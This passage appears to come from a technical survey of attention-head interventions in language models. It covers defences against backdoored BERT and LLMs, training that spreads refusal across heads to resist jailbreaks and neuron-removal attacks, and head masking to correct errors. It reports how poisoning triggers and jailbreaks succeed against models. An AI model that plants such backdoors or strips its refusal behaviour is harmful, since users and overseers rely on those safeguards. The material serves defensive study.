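where $L$ is the ordinary loss. For four tokens, the length $\|a_{l,h}\|_2$ is 0.5 if the attention is even and 1 if it is all on one token. The constant $\mu$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\lambda_l$ makes it stronger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance. Zhao and colleagues call this part attention normalisation.

They tested PURE against five attacks. BadNets, RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning all use rare words as triggers. BadNets only trains on the altered texts, while the other two also use techniques to strengthen the backdoor, and layerwise poisoning plants it in every layer. HiddenKiller uses the syntactic trigger and StyleBkd the style trigger. The table gives flip rates for BERT after fine-tuning on SST-2. The attacker had used either SST-2 or IMDB.

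| Attack and attacker's data | Fine-tuning | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE (both) | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, IMDB | 83.2% | 34.9% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| RIPPLe, IMDB | 97.4% | 57.5% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Layerwise, IMDB | 98.3% | 21.1% | 83.6% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| BadNets, SST-2 | 100% | 46.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| RIPPLe, SST-2 | 100% | 25.7% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
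| Layerwise, SST-2 | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| HiddenKiller, SST-2 | 41.7% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| StyleBkd, SST-2 | 35.4% | 27.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 17.8% |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, PURE comes close to the flip rate of an unpoisoned model, but the penalty does just as well without pruning. Pruning alone is also unreliable. For BadNets on IMDB, its flip rate had a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs. These results are therefore weak evidence for removing heads as a defense.

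Pruning matters more against the other attacks. When the attacker used layerwise poisoning on IMDB, the penalty alone barely helped, while pruning lowered the flip rate to 21.1%. Pruning also accounts for nearly all of PURE's effect on the syntactic trigger, and it works better without the penalty on the style trigger. But if the attacker uses layerwise poisoning and has the user's dataset, most of the backdoor survives even when pruning and the penalty are combined.

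PURE lowered BERT's clean accuracy by at most 2.8 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The program keeps removing heads until accuracy has fallen from about 92% to below 85%, and the second round of fine-tuning then recovers most of the loss. The small final drop therefore doesn't mean that the removed heads were useless on clean text.

### Leftover backdoor or ordinary damage?

A defence can itself make a model misclassify more texts. Zhao and colleagues also applied each defence to an unpoisoned BERT, so readers can separate this damage from any remaining effect of the backdoor. One alternative they tested, maximum entropy training, makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible and then fine-tunes the model.

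| Defence | Syntactic trigger: poisoned / unpoisoned | Style trigger: poisoned / unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% / 25.5% | 35.4% / 17.8% |
| Higher learning rate | 33.4% / 25.4% | 28.2% / 19.5% |
| Maximum entropy training | 49.2% / 27.5% | 29.8% / 20.4% |
| PURE | 34.5% / 30.3% | 29.5% / 23.2% |

With PURE, the poisoned model's flip rate on the syntactic trigger is only 4.3 points higher than the unpoisoned model's, compared with 7.9 points with the higher learning rate. On the style trigger, the differences are 6.3 and 8.7 points. PURE seems to remove more of the backdoor, but it also makes an unpoisoned model worse at classifying the rewritten texts. These two effects roughly cancel out, and the total flip rate is slightly lower with the higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate is also much simpler and takes about half as long.

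### Six ways to choose the heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested whether a better choice of heads would help against these two triggers. Despite the title, the model is again BERT. They compared six strategies:

- **Gradient:** remove the heads whose key matrices have the smallest loss gradients on clean text.
- **Gradient with penalties:** do the same, but fine-tune with L1 and L2 penalties.
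- **Layerwise variance:** remove the lowest-variance heads, from 20% in the early layers to 80% in the deepest.
- **Random ensemble:** remove random heads from several copies of the model and combine them.
- **Reinforcement learning:** usually remove the head with the lowest variance, but sometimes a random one.
- **Bayesian:** run the model repeatedly with random dropout and remove the heads with the lowest uncertainty.

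| Method | Flip rate, syntactic trigger | Flip rate, style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| PURE | 34.53% | 29.53% |
| Gradient | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient with penalties | 33.62% | 31.56% |
| Layerwise variance | 37.35% | 33.01% |
| Random ensemble | 37.54% | 32.31% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian | 37.37% | 29.52% |

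On the syntactic trigger, the backdoor adds about 16 points to the unpoisoned model's 25.5%. Gradient pruning removes 10 of those points, and the higher learning rate removes 8. The other five strategies do worse than the higher learning rate. On the style trigger, only reinforcement learning beats the higher learning rate, by 0.11 points. No strategy beats the higher learning rate on both triggers, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which strategy to pick.

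Even the advantage of gradient pruning is doubtful. The average flip rates for fine-tuning, the higher learning rate, maximum entropy training and PURE match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places, which suggests that Chapagain and colleagues copied them. But they describe a test set of 6,730 sentences, while Zhao and colleagues tested on 872. If that description is correct, the old and new results come from different test sets, and a gap of 1.6 points means little. There are also no results for the six strategies on an unpoisoned model.

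Removing heads at random worked about as well as choosing them by variance within each layer. The comparison is confounded because only the random method combines several models, but it casts doubt on the assumption that low variance on clean text identifies the heads a syntactic trigger uses. A syntactic trigger is spread over the whole sentence, so no single word has to attract the heads' attention.

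### Realigning heads instead of removing them

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, keep the suspect heads and retrain them. They observed that a trigger makes heads in a backdoored model attend to the text in unusually similar ways. For each head they compute

$$S_h = 1 - \bigl[0.7\,c_h + 0.3\,g_h\bigr]$$

where $c_h$ is the highest cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and any other head's, and $g_h$ is its gradient-based importance divided by the largest in the model. A head with $S_h$ below 0.3 is suspicious and one above 0.7 is safe. If $c_h$ is 0.99 and $g_h$ is 0.5, for example, $S_h$ is 0.16 and the head is suspicious.

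The program averages the attention patterns of the safe heads and trains the suspicious heads to match this average, while keeping the safe heads fixed. This realignment can harm ordinary performance, so the program then fine-tunes the model on a few clean texts. The safe heads get a learning rate 40 times that of the suspicious ones, which lets the model recover without relearning the backdoor.

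Jin and colleagues compared this method with PURE on five attacks, two classification tasks and two models. The method had a lower attack success rate than PURE in all 20 cases and higher clean accuracy in 18. The table gives both measures for sentiment classification.

| Model and trigger | No defence | PURE | Realignment only | Head-wise fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 92.7% / 99.7% | 90.6% / 17.0% | 83.4% / 18.4% | 92.4% / 53.4% | 91.1% / 11.2% |
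| BERT, syntactic | 89.3% / 94.2% | 88.4% / 35.3% | 81.1% / 15.0% | 90.2% / 67.3% | 90.0% / 15.7% |
| Llama2-7B, rare word | 86.9% / 88.7% | 82.4% / 33.5% | 80.2% / 23.4% | 85.1% / 56.2% | 85.2% / 25.6% |
| Llama2-7B, syntactic | 81.6% / 83.3% | 79.4% / 40.2% | 79.3% / 24.4% | 82.5% / 62.5% | 82.0% / 20.2% |

Realignment accounts for most of the defense's effect on the backdoor, which supports the assumption that the trigger works through particular heads. But it also lowers BERT's clean accuracy by 8 to 9 points, so the suspect heads apparently matter on clean text too. Some of that loss may come from forcing many heads into the same average pattern, which could be more harmful than switching them off.

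The new method has an advantage over PURE in this comparison because it identifies suspicious heads from the incoming text, which may contain the trigger, while PURE uses only clean texts. However, the new method can't repair a model until someone has used the trigger on it. Jin and colleagues also didn't try removing the suspicious heads, so the improvement could come from identifying them more accurately rather than from realigning them.

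They don't report how often an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's answer. The 15.7% for BERT on the syntactic trigger is below the 25.5% that the two earlier teams measured without a backdoor. But the target label here is negative, while Zhao and colleagues used positive, and rewriting may affect positive reviews less.

### Backdoors in larger language models

Experiments on larger models give better evidence that backdoors depend on particular heads. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse any request that started with a nonsense phrase, then trained a mask to find the heads responsible. Masking 3.6% of the heads, about 37 of 1,024, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.6%, or to 14.4% on questions from another dataset. The model's scores on GSM8K and MMLU changed by less than a point, but HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible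 continuation, fell from 56.6% to 53.7%.

This result supports all three assumptions and required no retraining to repair the model. However, the mask was trained on texts containing the trigger, which the user of a downloaded model wouldn't have. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found that the location of heads matters, since giving single heads a uniform attention pattern weakened a poisoned language model's backdoor most when those heads were in layers 5 and 11.

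Backdoors planted earlier in training may be harder to separate from ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger, planted during pretraining, switches the output to another language. The heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Removing the trigger heads could therefore also damage the model's normal control over which language it writes in.

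How researchers count successful attacks can also make removal look more effective than it is. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a language model cause a backdoor. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced their ablation results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B but disputed the use of attack success rate as the measure. If the backdoor makes a model answer "I am sorry", a pruned model that answers "We are sorry" counts as free of the backdoor although it still refuses. The *SafeSeek* results are less open to this objection because Yu, Fu and colleagues also measured how much the answers to triggered requests overlapped with normal reference answers. That score rose from 2.9% to 63.4% after they masked the heads.

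Recent defences for text-generating models don't always target heads. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for tokens that act like a trigger, then prune the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. In six models, pruning 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% relative to its original level, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. Unlike the *SafeSeek* experiment, this method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

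## Spreading refusal behaviour across more heads

A behaviour that depends on a few heads is easy to remove, which is useful if it is a backdoor but a weakness if it is a safeguard. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, and *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) both found that language models' refusal of harmful requests depends on a small share of heads. Huang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four models with random heads switched off, so that refusal would depend on more of them. The models then gave far fewer harmful responses under attack and lost little ability. But there are no results for the same fine-tuning with all heads left on, so the gain could also come from the extra training on refusals.

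Not every study finds that refusal is so concentrated. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off up to 20 of the heads ranked most important for safety changed at most one refusal in each of three models.

### The training objective

Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD) uses two sets of examples. One contains 256 harmful instructions that Qi, Panda and colleagues compiled for *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). The other contains ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. For both sets, the model learns to give the same responses it gave before fine-tuning. Models like these normally refuse harmful instructions, so most responses in the first set should be refusals, though Huang and colleagues don't mention removing any that weren't.

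With $D_H$ for the harmful set and $D_B$ for the benign one, fine-tuning minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_H}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\beta_1}(y\mid x)\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\beta_2}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to instruction $x$ when each head is off with probability $\beta$. The drop rate is 0.5 on harmful instructions ($\beta_1$) and 0 on benign ones ($\beta_2$). The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the benign examples count for 0.8. If the loss is 3 on the harmful examples and 1 on the benign ones, for example, the total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

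On harmful instructions, the program switches off about half the heads in every layer and doubles the output of the rest. If refusal relied on ten particular heads, all ten would be on only about 0.1% of the time, so the model has to learn to refuse without some of them. On benign instructions, all heads stay on and the examples carry more weight, to keep the model's answers as they were.

A similar method shows why the benign examples matter. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) masks feed-forward neurons on harmful examples only and trains the model to keep its original answers on benign ones. Without the benign training, refusal phrases appeared in 27 to 73 of 100 answers to school-level maths problems, depending on the model, compared with none when it was included.

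### Results

Huang and colleagues tested AHD against four jailbreak attacks, which alter the wording of a harmful request to get the model to answer it. They used another language model to classify each response as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after AHD.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
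| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

Qwen-2 had the weakest result, still giving harmful responses to 21% of requests under AutoDAN-HGA. The rates of zero are also uncertain because the test set seems to have had only 50 requests. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 5% would give no harmful responses to 50 requests about 8% of the time.

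The next table shows the effect on ordinary abilities and on over-refusal, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses. MMLU (the exam) and GSM8K (the maths problems) appeared in earlier sections, and ARC is a set of science questions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.4 → 45.6 | 44.2 → 41.7 | 23.0 → 21.4 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
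| Llama-3-8B | 65.0 → 63.8 | 52.9 → 51.9 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 54.2 → 53.2 | 39.6 → 39.9 | 50.3 → 49.9 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 69.9 → 70.0 | 51.1 → 50.1 | 73.2 → 73.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

Huang and colleagues ran seven ability tests on each of the four models. Of the 28 scores, 18 fell, 9 rose and one stayed the same. The largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on ARC. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but together they suggest a slight loss of ability. The paper does not establish whether AHD or the narrow set of benign examples caused it.

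Over-refusal of harmless requests rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models, so AHD doesn't work by making models refuse everything. But Llama-2 already refused about four in five of these requests. Qwen-2 refused by far the fewest, and it was also the easiest to attack after AHD.

### Did spreading cause the gain?

To check whether AHD had spread refusal across more heads, Huang and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the heads most important for refusal. They identified these heads separately in each trained model, which a fair test requires. Harmful responses increased much more slowly in the models trained with AHD.

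However, the model could pass this test by learning to refuse whenever heads are missing, whatever the request, because heads are masked in training only on harmful instructions. Masking heads would then trigger refusals even if the ability to recognise harmful requests were still concentrated in as few heads as before. Asking the models harmless questions with the same heads masked would show whether this happens, but Huang and colleagues report no such test.

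In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a method that disables neurons. They disable them on both harmful and harmless training examples, which removes the shortcut. After an attack that deleted neurons important for refusal, their two models still answered 100% and 95% of harmless requests.

Even if AHD does spread refusal, that may not be what stops jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is the same fine-tuning with $\beta_1$ set to 0. The closest they come is a footnote, where they warn that drop rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can lead to overfitting and a notable loss of ability. They give no figures there and don't mention resistance to attack.

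It is hard to guess how the control would have turned out. The model already gives its own responses a high probability, so without dropout it would have little to learn from them. But training on the same 256 responses ten times could make its refusals even more probable, which might be enough to defeat some attacks.

A fair control would also have to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on 120 examples without treating any heads specially. The resulting model withstood 97% of attacks, but it answered only 10% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 53% to 24%, about chance level.

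Huang and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the attacks again for the AHD models. They ran the attackers' official code, which suggests that they ran it separately on each model. If they instead reused prompts optimised for the original models, the results would be much less impressive. They also didn't test an attack designed to counter AHD.

### Controls in experiments on neurons

Three 2026 studies apply the same idea to feed-forward neurons, and all three include the control that is missing for AHD. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

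| Study and attack | No defence | Refusal training without masking | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, AutoDAN jailbreak | 31% | 9% | 1% |
| Gao and colleagues, neuron removal | 89% | 71% | 4% |
| Xie and colleagues, neuron removal | 89% | 7–12% | 3% |
| Ying and colleagues, neuron removal, three models | 75–83% | 38–72% | 1–2% |

The first two rows come from Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*. They mask the 5% of neurons in each layer that best distinguish harmful from benign requests, and update this list every 200 steps. The safety part of their loss is

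$$L_{\text{safe}} = L_{\text{ref}} + L_{\text{ref}}^{\text{masked}} + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{masked}}\,\|\,p_{\text{normal}}\bigr)$$

The first two terms train the model to refuse harmful requests, both with all its neurons active and with the chosen ones masked. The third is 0 when masking leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged, and grows as masking changes them more.

Refusal training alone provided most of the protection against jailbreaks. It lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 25% to 9%, and the full method lowered it to 1%. Against neuron removal, refusal training alone helped much less, and most of the improvement came only with the full method. If AHD is similar, refusal training alone, which is the missing control, could account for much of its success against jailbreaks, even though head dropout makes refusal harder to remove.

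Masking alone also did not help. When Gao and colleagues used masking but left out the third term, AutoDAN succeeded 10% of the time and neuron removal 78%, slightly worse than refusal training without masking. AHD has no such term, but it switches off a random half of the heads instead of a chosen few, so the two methods may behave differently.

Ying and colleagues tested masking neurons at random. Out of 313 attacks, 103 to 217 succeeded with random masks, barely fewer than the 120 to 225 that succeeded with no mask. Only 2 to 7 succeeded when chosen neurons were masked. But the masks covered only about 1% of the neurons. If refusal relied on ten neurons, a random mask of that size would miss all ten about 90% of the time, while AHD almost always switches off some of any ten heads. The failure of small random masks is therefore weak evidence against AHD.

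Xie and colleagues combine a fixed mask on the 8,000 neurons most important for refusal with random dropout of 15% of the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, 9 of 313 attacks succeeded against the combination. Between 21 and 38 succeeded against each of ordinary fine-tuning, the mask alone and the dropout alone, which is the range in the table. Dropout alone, the version closest to AHD, was therefore not clearly different from ordinary fine-tuning.

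Ordinary refusal training was far more effective for Xie and colleagues than for Ying and colleagues, although both used much the same attack. The two teams used different models and training recipes, and the outcome evidently depends heavily on these choices. The control for AHD therefore has to be run on the same models and data as AHD itself.

Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't protect against every internal attack. Xie and colleagues tried an attack that doesn't target individual neurons, and it succeeded on 289 of 313 requests to Qwen2.5-7B with the defence, compared with 299 without it. The same defence worked much better on a small Llama model, reducing successful attacks from 133 to 17.

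These studies give better evidence about attackers who adapt than the AHD paper does. Ying and colleagues reran the attack's neuron selection on each defended model. Gao and colleagues tested two attacks designed with full knowledge of their method. These succeeded 9% and 5% of the time, compared with 83% and 75% on an undefended model. Both attacks remove neurons, so the results don't show how well prompts written to defeat the defence would work. None of the three studies compares its method with AHD.

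### Other ways to protect refusal

Two related defences disable the model's internal refusal signal instead of individual heads or neurons. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes the signal at random during fine-tuning, so that the model must relearn to refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) disables every refusal signal found so far in each round of training and trains the model to refuse without them. Like AHD, it leaves the model intact on benign prompts, but it also filters the training data by keyword so that the harmful set contains only refusals.

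Obidov and colleagues' method multiplies the outputs of about 20% of the heads by positive numbers, without changing the model's weights or trying to spread refusal across more heads. These numbers can weaken or strengthen a head but never switch it off. A small function calculates each number from the head's query at every token of the prompt. Training selects the heads and fits this function at the same time.

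After training on 120 examples, this method raised the share of attacks that four models withstood from 43–87% to 97–100%. It worked best when applied to 20% to 30% of the heads and got worse with more. A model can therefore become much harder to attack without a method designed to spread refusal, which is another reason why AHD's results under attack don't prove that it spreads refusal. Scaling heads increased over-refusal by about 4 to 6 points in all four models. AHD did better on this measure, although the tests differed.

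The choice of heads matters for this kind of defence. *ASGuard* (2025), which also scales selected heads, found that scaling heads outside its selection had a negligible effect on attacks.

Huang and colleagues did not test AHD on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small share of heads in such models suppress refusal. AHD would switch these heads off as often as any others, so during part of training, refusal would be suppressed less than it is when the model is in use.

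## Switching off heads at inference to correct errors

Some attention heads make a trained model's answers worse on some inputs, so masking them can correct errors without retraining. In tests from 2025 and 2026, masking them typically raised accuracy by a few points. The largest gains depend on information a user wouldn't have, such as which of several answers is correct or at which word the model went wrong.

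### Fixed masks and per-input masks

A fixed mask switches off the same heads for every input, while a per-input mask can switch off different heads for different inputs. Routers that skip heads to save time also choose heads for each input, but a corrective mask is used to improve the answer.

A fixed mask, which switches off the same heads for every question, improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and masking a certain head corrects 10 wrong answers but spoils 10 right ones. Masking that head for every question would leave the score at 60. If a program could tell in advance which wrong answers the mask would correct, and applied it only to those questions, the score would rise to 70.

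Whether a mask raises accuracy overall also depends on the model's accuracy without it. Suppose a mask corrects 10% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. A model that is right half the time gains 5 percentage points and loses 2.5, while one that is right 90% of the time gains 1 and loses 4.5.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) masks up to 800 heads while a model predicts program code. The experiments use 1,000 tokens that the model originally predicted correctly and 1,000 that it got wrong, and compare masking the chosen heads with masking an equal number of random ones. Counting both corrections and losses is sound, but a net gain on this even mix could be a net loss in use, where a good model gets most tokens right and so has more correct predictions to lose.

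### How SPRINT matches heads to questions

Nguyen and colleagues found that removing a single head sometimes raised a model's mathematics score, so they built SPRINT, a method that chooses which head to mask for each input. SPRINT gives every candidate head a vector, turns each question into a vector of the same length, and masks the head whose vector is closest to the question's.

To train it, they took a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that specialises in mathematics. They masked each of the 12 heads in five layers in turn, which gives 60 variants of the model, and recorded which variants solved which of 1,500 training questions per dataset. A ready-made text-embedding model and a learned linear map turn question $i$ into a vector $q_i$. With $v_j$ for the vector of head $j$, and $M_i^+$ for the heads whose removal gives a correct answer, the main part of the loss for that question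 is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in M_i^+} e^{-\|q_i-v_j\|^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|q_i-v_j\|^2}}$$

Suppose three heads are at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the question, and removing either the first or the third gives the right answer. The fraction is then 0.76 and the loss 0.28. Training lowers the loss by moving the question closer to those two heads and away from the second. If every variant solves a question, the fraction is 1 and the loss is 0, so the program learns only from questions on which the variants disagree.

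A second term pushes apart the vectors of heads whose removal tends to give the same results. Without it, removing any of the heads closest to a question might give the same answer, and SPRINT would gain little from generating several answers.

SPRINT uses these answers for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a judge picks the best. The answers usually differ because the program chooses each token partly at random. SPRINT instead masks a different one of the N nearest heads for each answer and always takes the most probable token, so the answers differ only because of the masks.

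### What the right mask adds

Nguyen and colleagues count a question as solved if at least one of the N answers is correct, a measure called Pass@N. Pass@N rises as the answers become more varied, even if no single answer gets better. If four answers each have an independent 50% chance of being right, at least one is right 94% of the time. A user without an answer key still has to work out which answer is correct.

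The result for N = 1 is therefore the most informative, because a judge has no choice to make when there is only one answer. SPRINT beat both of its baselines for nearly all values of N on MATH500 and GSM8K, and its lead was largest when N was 1 to 4. This is fairly good evidence that SPRINT picks useful masks and doesn't just add variety.

One baseline was ordinary random sampling, and the other masked heads drawn at random from those whose removal had solved the most training questions. Because the second baseline already used good masks, SPRINT's lead over it should come from matching heads to questions. However, no baseline always masked the single head whose removal had solved the most training questions. That fixed mask could do better than a random draw from the good heads, so choosing a mask for each question may help less than it appears to.

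The single-head experiments that led to SPRINT have a different problem, which is that the best mask was chosen after the answers were known. The 16% gain on counting and probability, for example, amounts to about six questions, since MATH500 has only 38 on that subject.

Nguyen and colleagues list the effect of removing each of the 12 heads in one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, removing a head raised the geometry score from 49% to 55% but lowered the number theory score from 89% to 86%. The average change across all subjects, weighted by the number of questions, was less than half a point, so removing a head mostly changed which questions the model solved rather than how many.

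If so, picking the best head to mask for each subject after seeing the scores would show a gain even if every mask were useless. Suppose 12 masks change a score at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best will look about 8 points better than no mask, on average. SPRINT avoids this mistake by training on some questions and testing on others.

### Correcting one token at a time

A model can also switch masks in the middle of an answer. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied problems that need the usual skills but more steps, such as multiplying longer numbers, and found that a few kinds of mistake account for most failures. In a 50-step task that requires tracking a changing state, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name.

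At the tokens where Qwen2.5-7B made such mistakes, masking any one of four heads raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on average. The heads that support wrong predictions hardly overlapped with those that support right ones, apart from some basic heads in early layers that both need. This separation is what makes a corrective mask possible. The method built on it, test-time correction of reasoning (TCR), works as follows:

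1. The model generates text normally while the program measures the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain.
2. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a small language model reads the text so far and ranks 8 to 10 candidate heads.
3. The program masks each of the top three heads separately and takes a majority vote on the next token.

The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks. In the last column, the program knew exactly where the errors were.

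| Model | No mask | TCR | TCR with known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

For Qwen2.5, about two thirds of the 19.6-point gain in the last column depends on knowing where the errors are. Detecting errors therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than correcting them. The strongest model, Qwen3, gained the least, partly because it already scored above 95% on three of the tasks.

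Two controls support the choice of heads. Since TCR acts only when the model is uncertain, any change at those points might help. Li and colleagues tested this by ruling out the model's first choice of token and drawing another. This helped slightly on the state-tracking task but made results much worse on multiplication and on a coding task. They also replaced the trained selector with a random choice among the candidate heads, which did worse on all three tasks tested.

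TCR also transfers reasonably well to new tasks. The selector learned from errors on five of the seven tasks. On new examples from those five, it picked a head that corrected Qwen2.5's error 79.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% on the other two tasks. Llama 3's rate fell further, from 80.8% to 35.5%. Even so, average accuracy across the four models rose by 4.2 points on the two new tasks, close to the 5.2-point gain on the other five. Each task had only about 100 questions, so results for single tasks are noisy. Llama 3, for example, lost a point on one of the new tasks.

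### Entrainment heads

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to favour words that have appeared in its context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, discovered it with prompts such as "Japan is in Asia" followed by a question asking which continent Greece is in. The first sentence makes the wrong answer "Asia" more likely. Even a single random word placed before a question becomes more likely to be the model's answer.

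Researchers trained a separate mask on Llama-3.1-8B for each type of fact. The mask for capital cities switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. When the context contained a false statement about another country's capital, the distracting word from that statement ranked 38th on average among possible next tokens. Masking the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, fairly close to its rank of 1,757th without any context. Other types of fact needed different heads, from 30 for national languages to 110 for companies' products, so a fixed mask suits only one type of question.

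Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that work across types. They measure how much more readily a model repeats a whole sentence from its context. For a context sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens and a question $q$, entrainment is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log p(c_i\mid c,q,c_{<i})-\log p(c_i\mid q,c_{<i})\Bigr]$$

where $c_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the sentence before token $i$. The average over six models was 2.02, which means that having the sentence in the context made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely ($e^{2.02}$).

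Liu and Chu found the heads by training one mask for each of 16 types of fact. The loss rewards a model for preferring the answer it would give without the context over the context sentence. It also penalises masking many heads and changing next-token predictions when there is no context. The shared heads, 2% to 4% of all heads, are those that at least 8 of the 16 masks switch off. The table gives averages over the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

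| Heads masked | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with distracting context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads, as many as the shared ones | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| A separate set for each type of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The random-mask controls left entrainment unchanged and lowered accuracy more than the shared mask did, so the shared mask's effect on entrainment comes from the particular heads it switches off.

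But lower entrainment doesn't guarantee better answers. The separate masks removed nearly all entrainment but raised accuracy with context by only 1.4 points. The shared mask did better, although it recovered less than a quarter of the 16.8 points by which the context had lowered accuracy. It raised accuracy in five of the six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 points. The smallest gain, in the base version of Gemma, is doubtful because the shared mask raised accuracy from 7.8% to 9.3%, while random masks raised it to 10.4%.

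Since the shared mask gains 3.8 points with a distracting context and loses 2.3 without one, it raises average accuracy only if more than about 38% of prompts contain such a context. The mask works better for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, because they lost almost no accuracy without context. With a distracting context, it raised the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the intact model's 82.8% without context.

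A more serious objection is that the context in these tests never contains the right answer. The loss also favours the answer the model would give without the context, so a model that ignored its context would do well. But people often give a model a document because it contains the answer, and a mask against entrainment could make the model worse at finding it.

The earlier study is somewhat reassuring, because Llama could still learn spelling correction and translation from examples in its prompt with the 36 capital-city heads masked, losing at most 3 points. But these are different heads from the shared ones, and copying an answer from a document is closer to entrainment than learning from examples is. Liu and Chu also tested the shared mask on the same 16 types of fact used to find it, so it may work less well on others.

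### Heads tied to confident errors

A fixed mask can also target how sure a model is of its answers. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, mask heads tied to errors that a model makes with high confidence. Their method, CoCHI, adapts the gates of Nam and colleagues:

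1. The program sorts the model's answers to some multiple-choice questions into four groups, depending on whether they are right or wrong and whether the model's confidence is above or below 50%.
2. For each group, it fits a gate for every head so that the model keeps giving the same answers, once with pressure to close the gates and once with pressure to open them.
3. It lists the heads that support the confident wrong answers, meaning that their gates stay open both times. It adds the heads that don't support the confident right answers.
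4. It ranks the list by the larger of each head's two gate values and masks the top few for every input.

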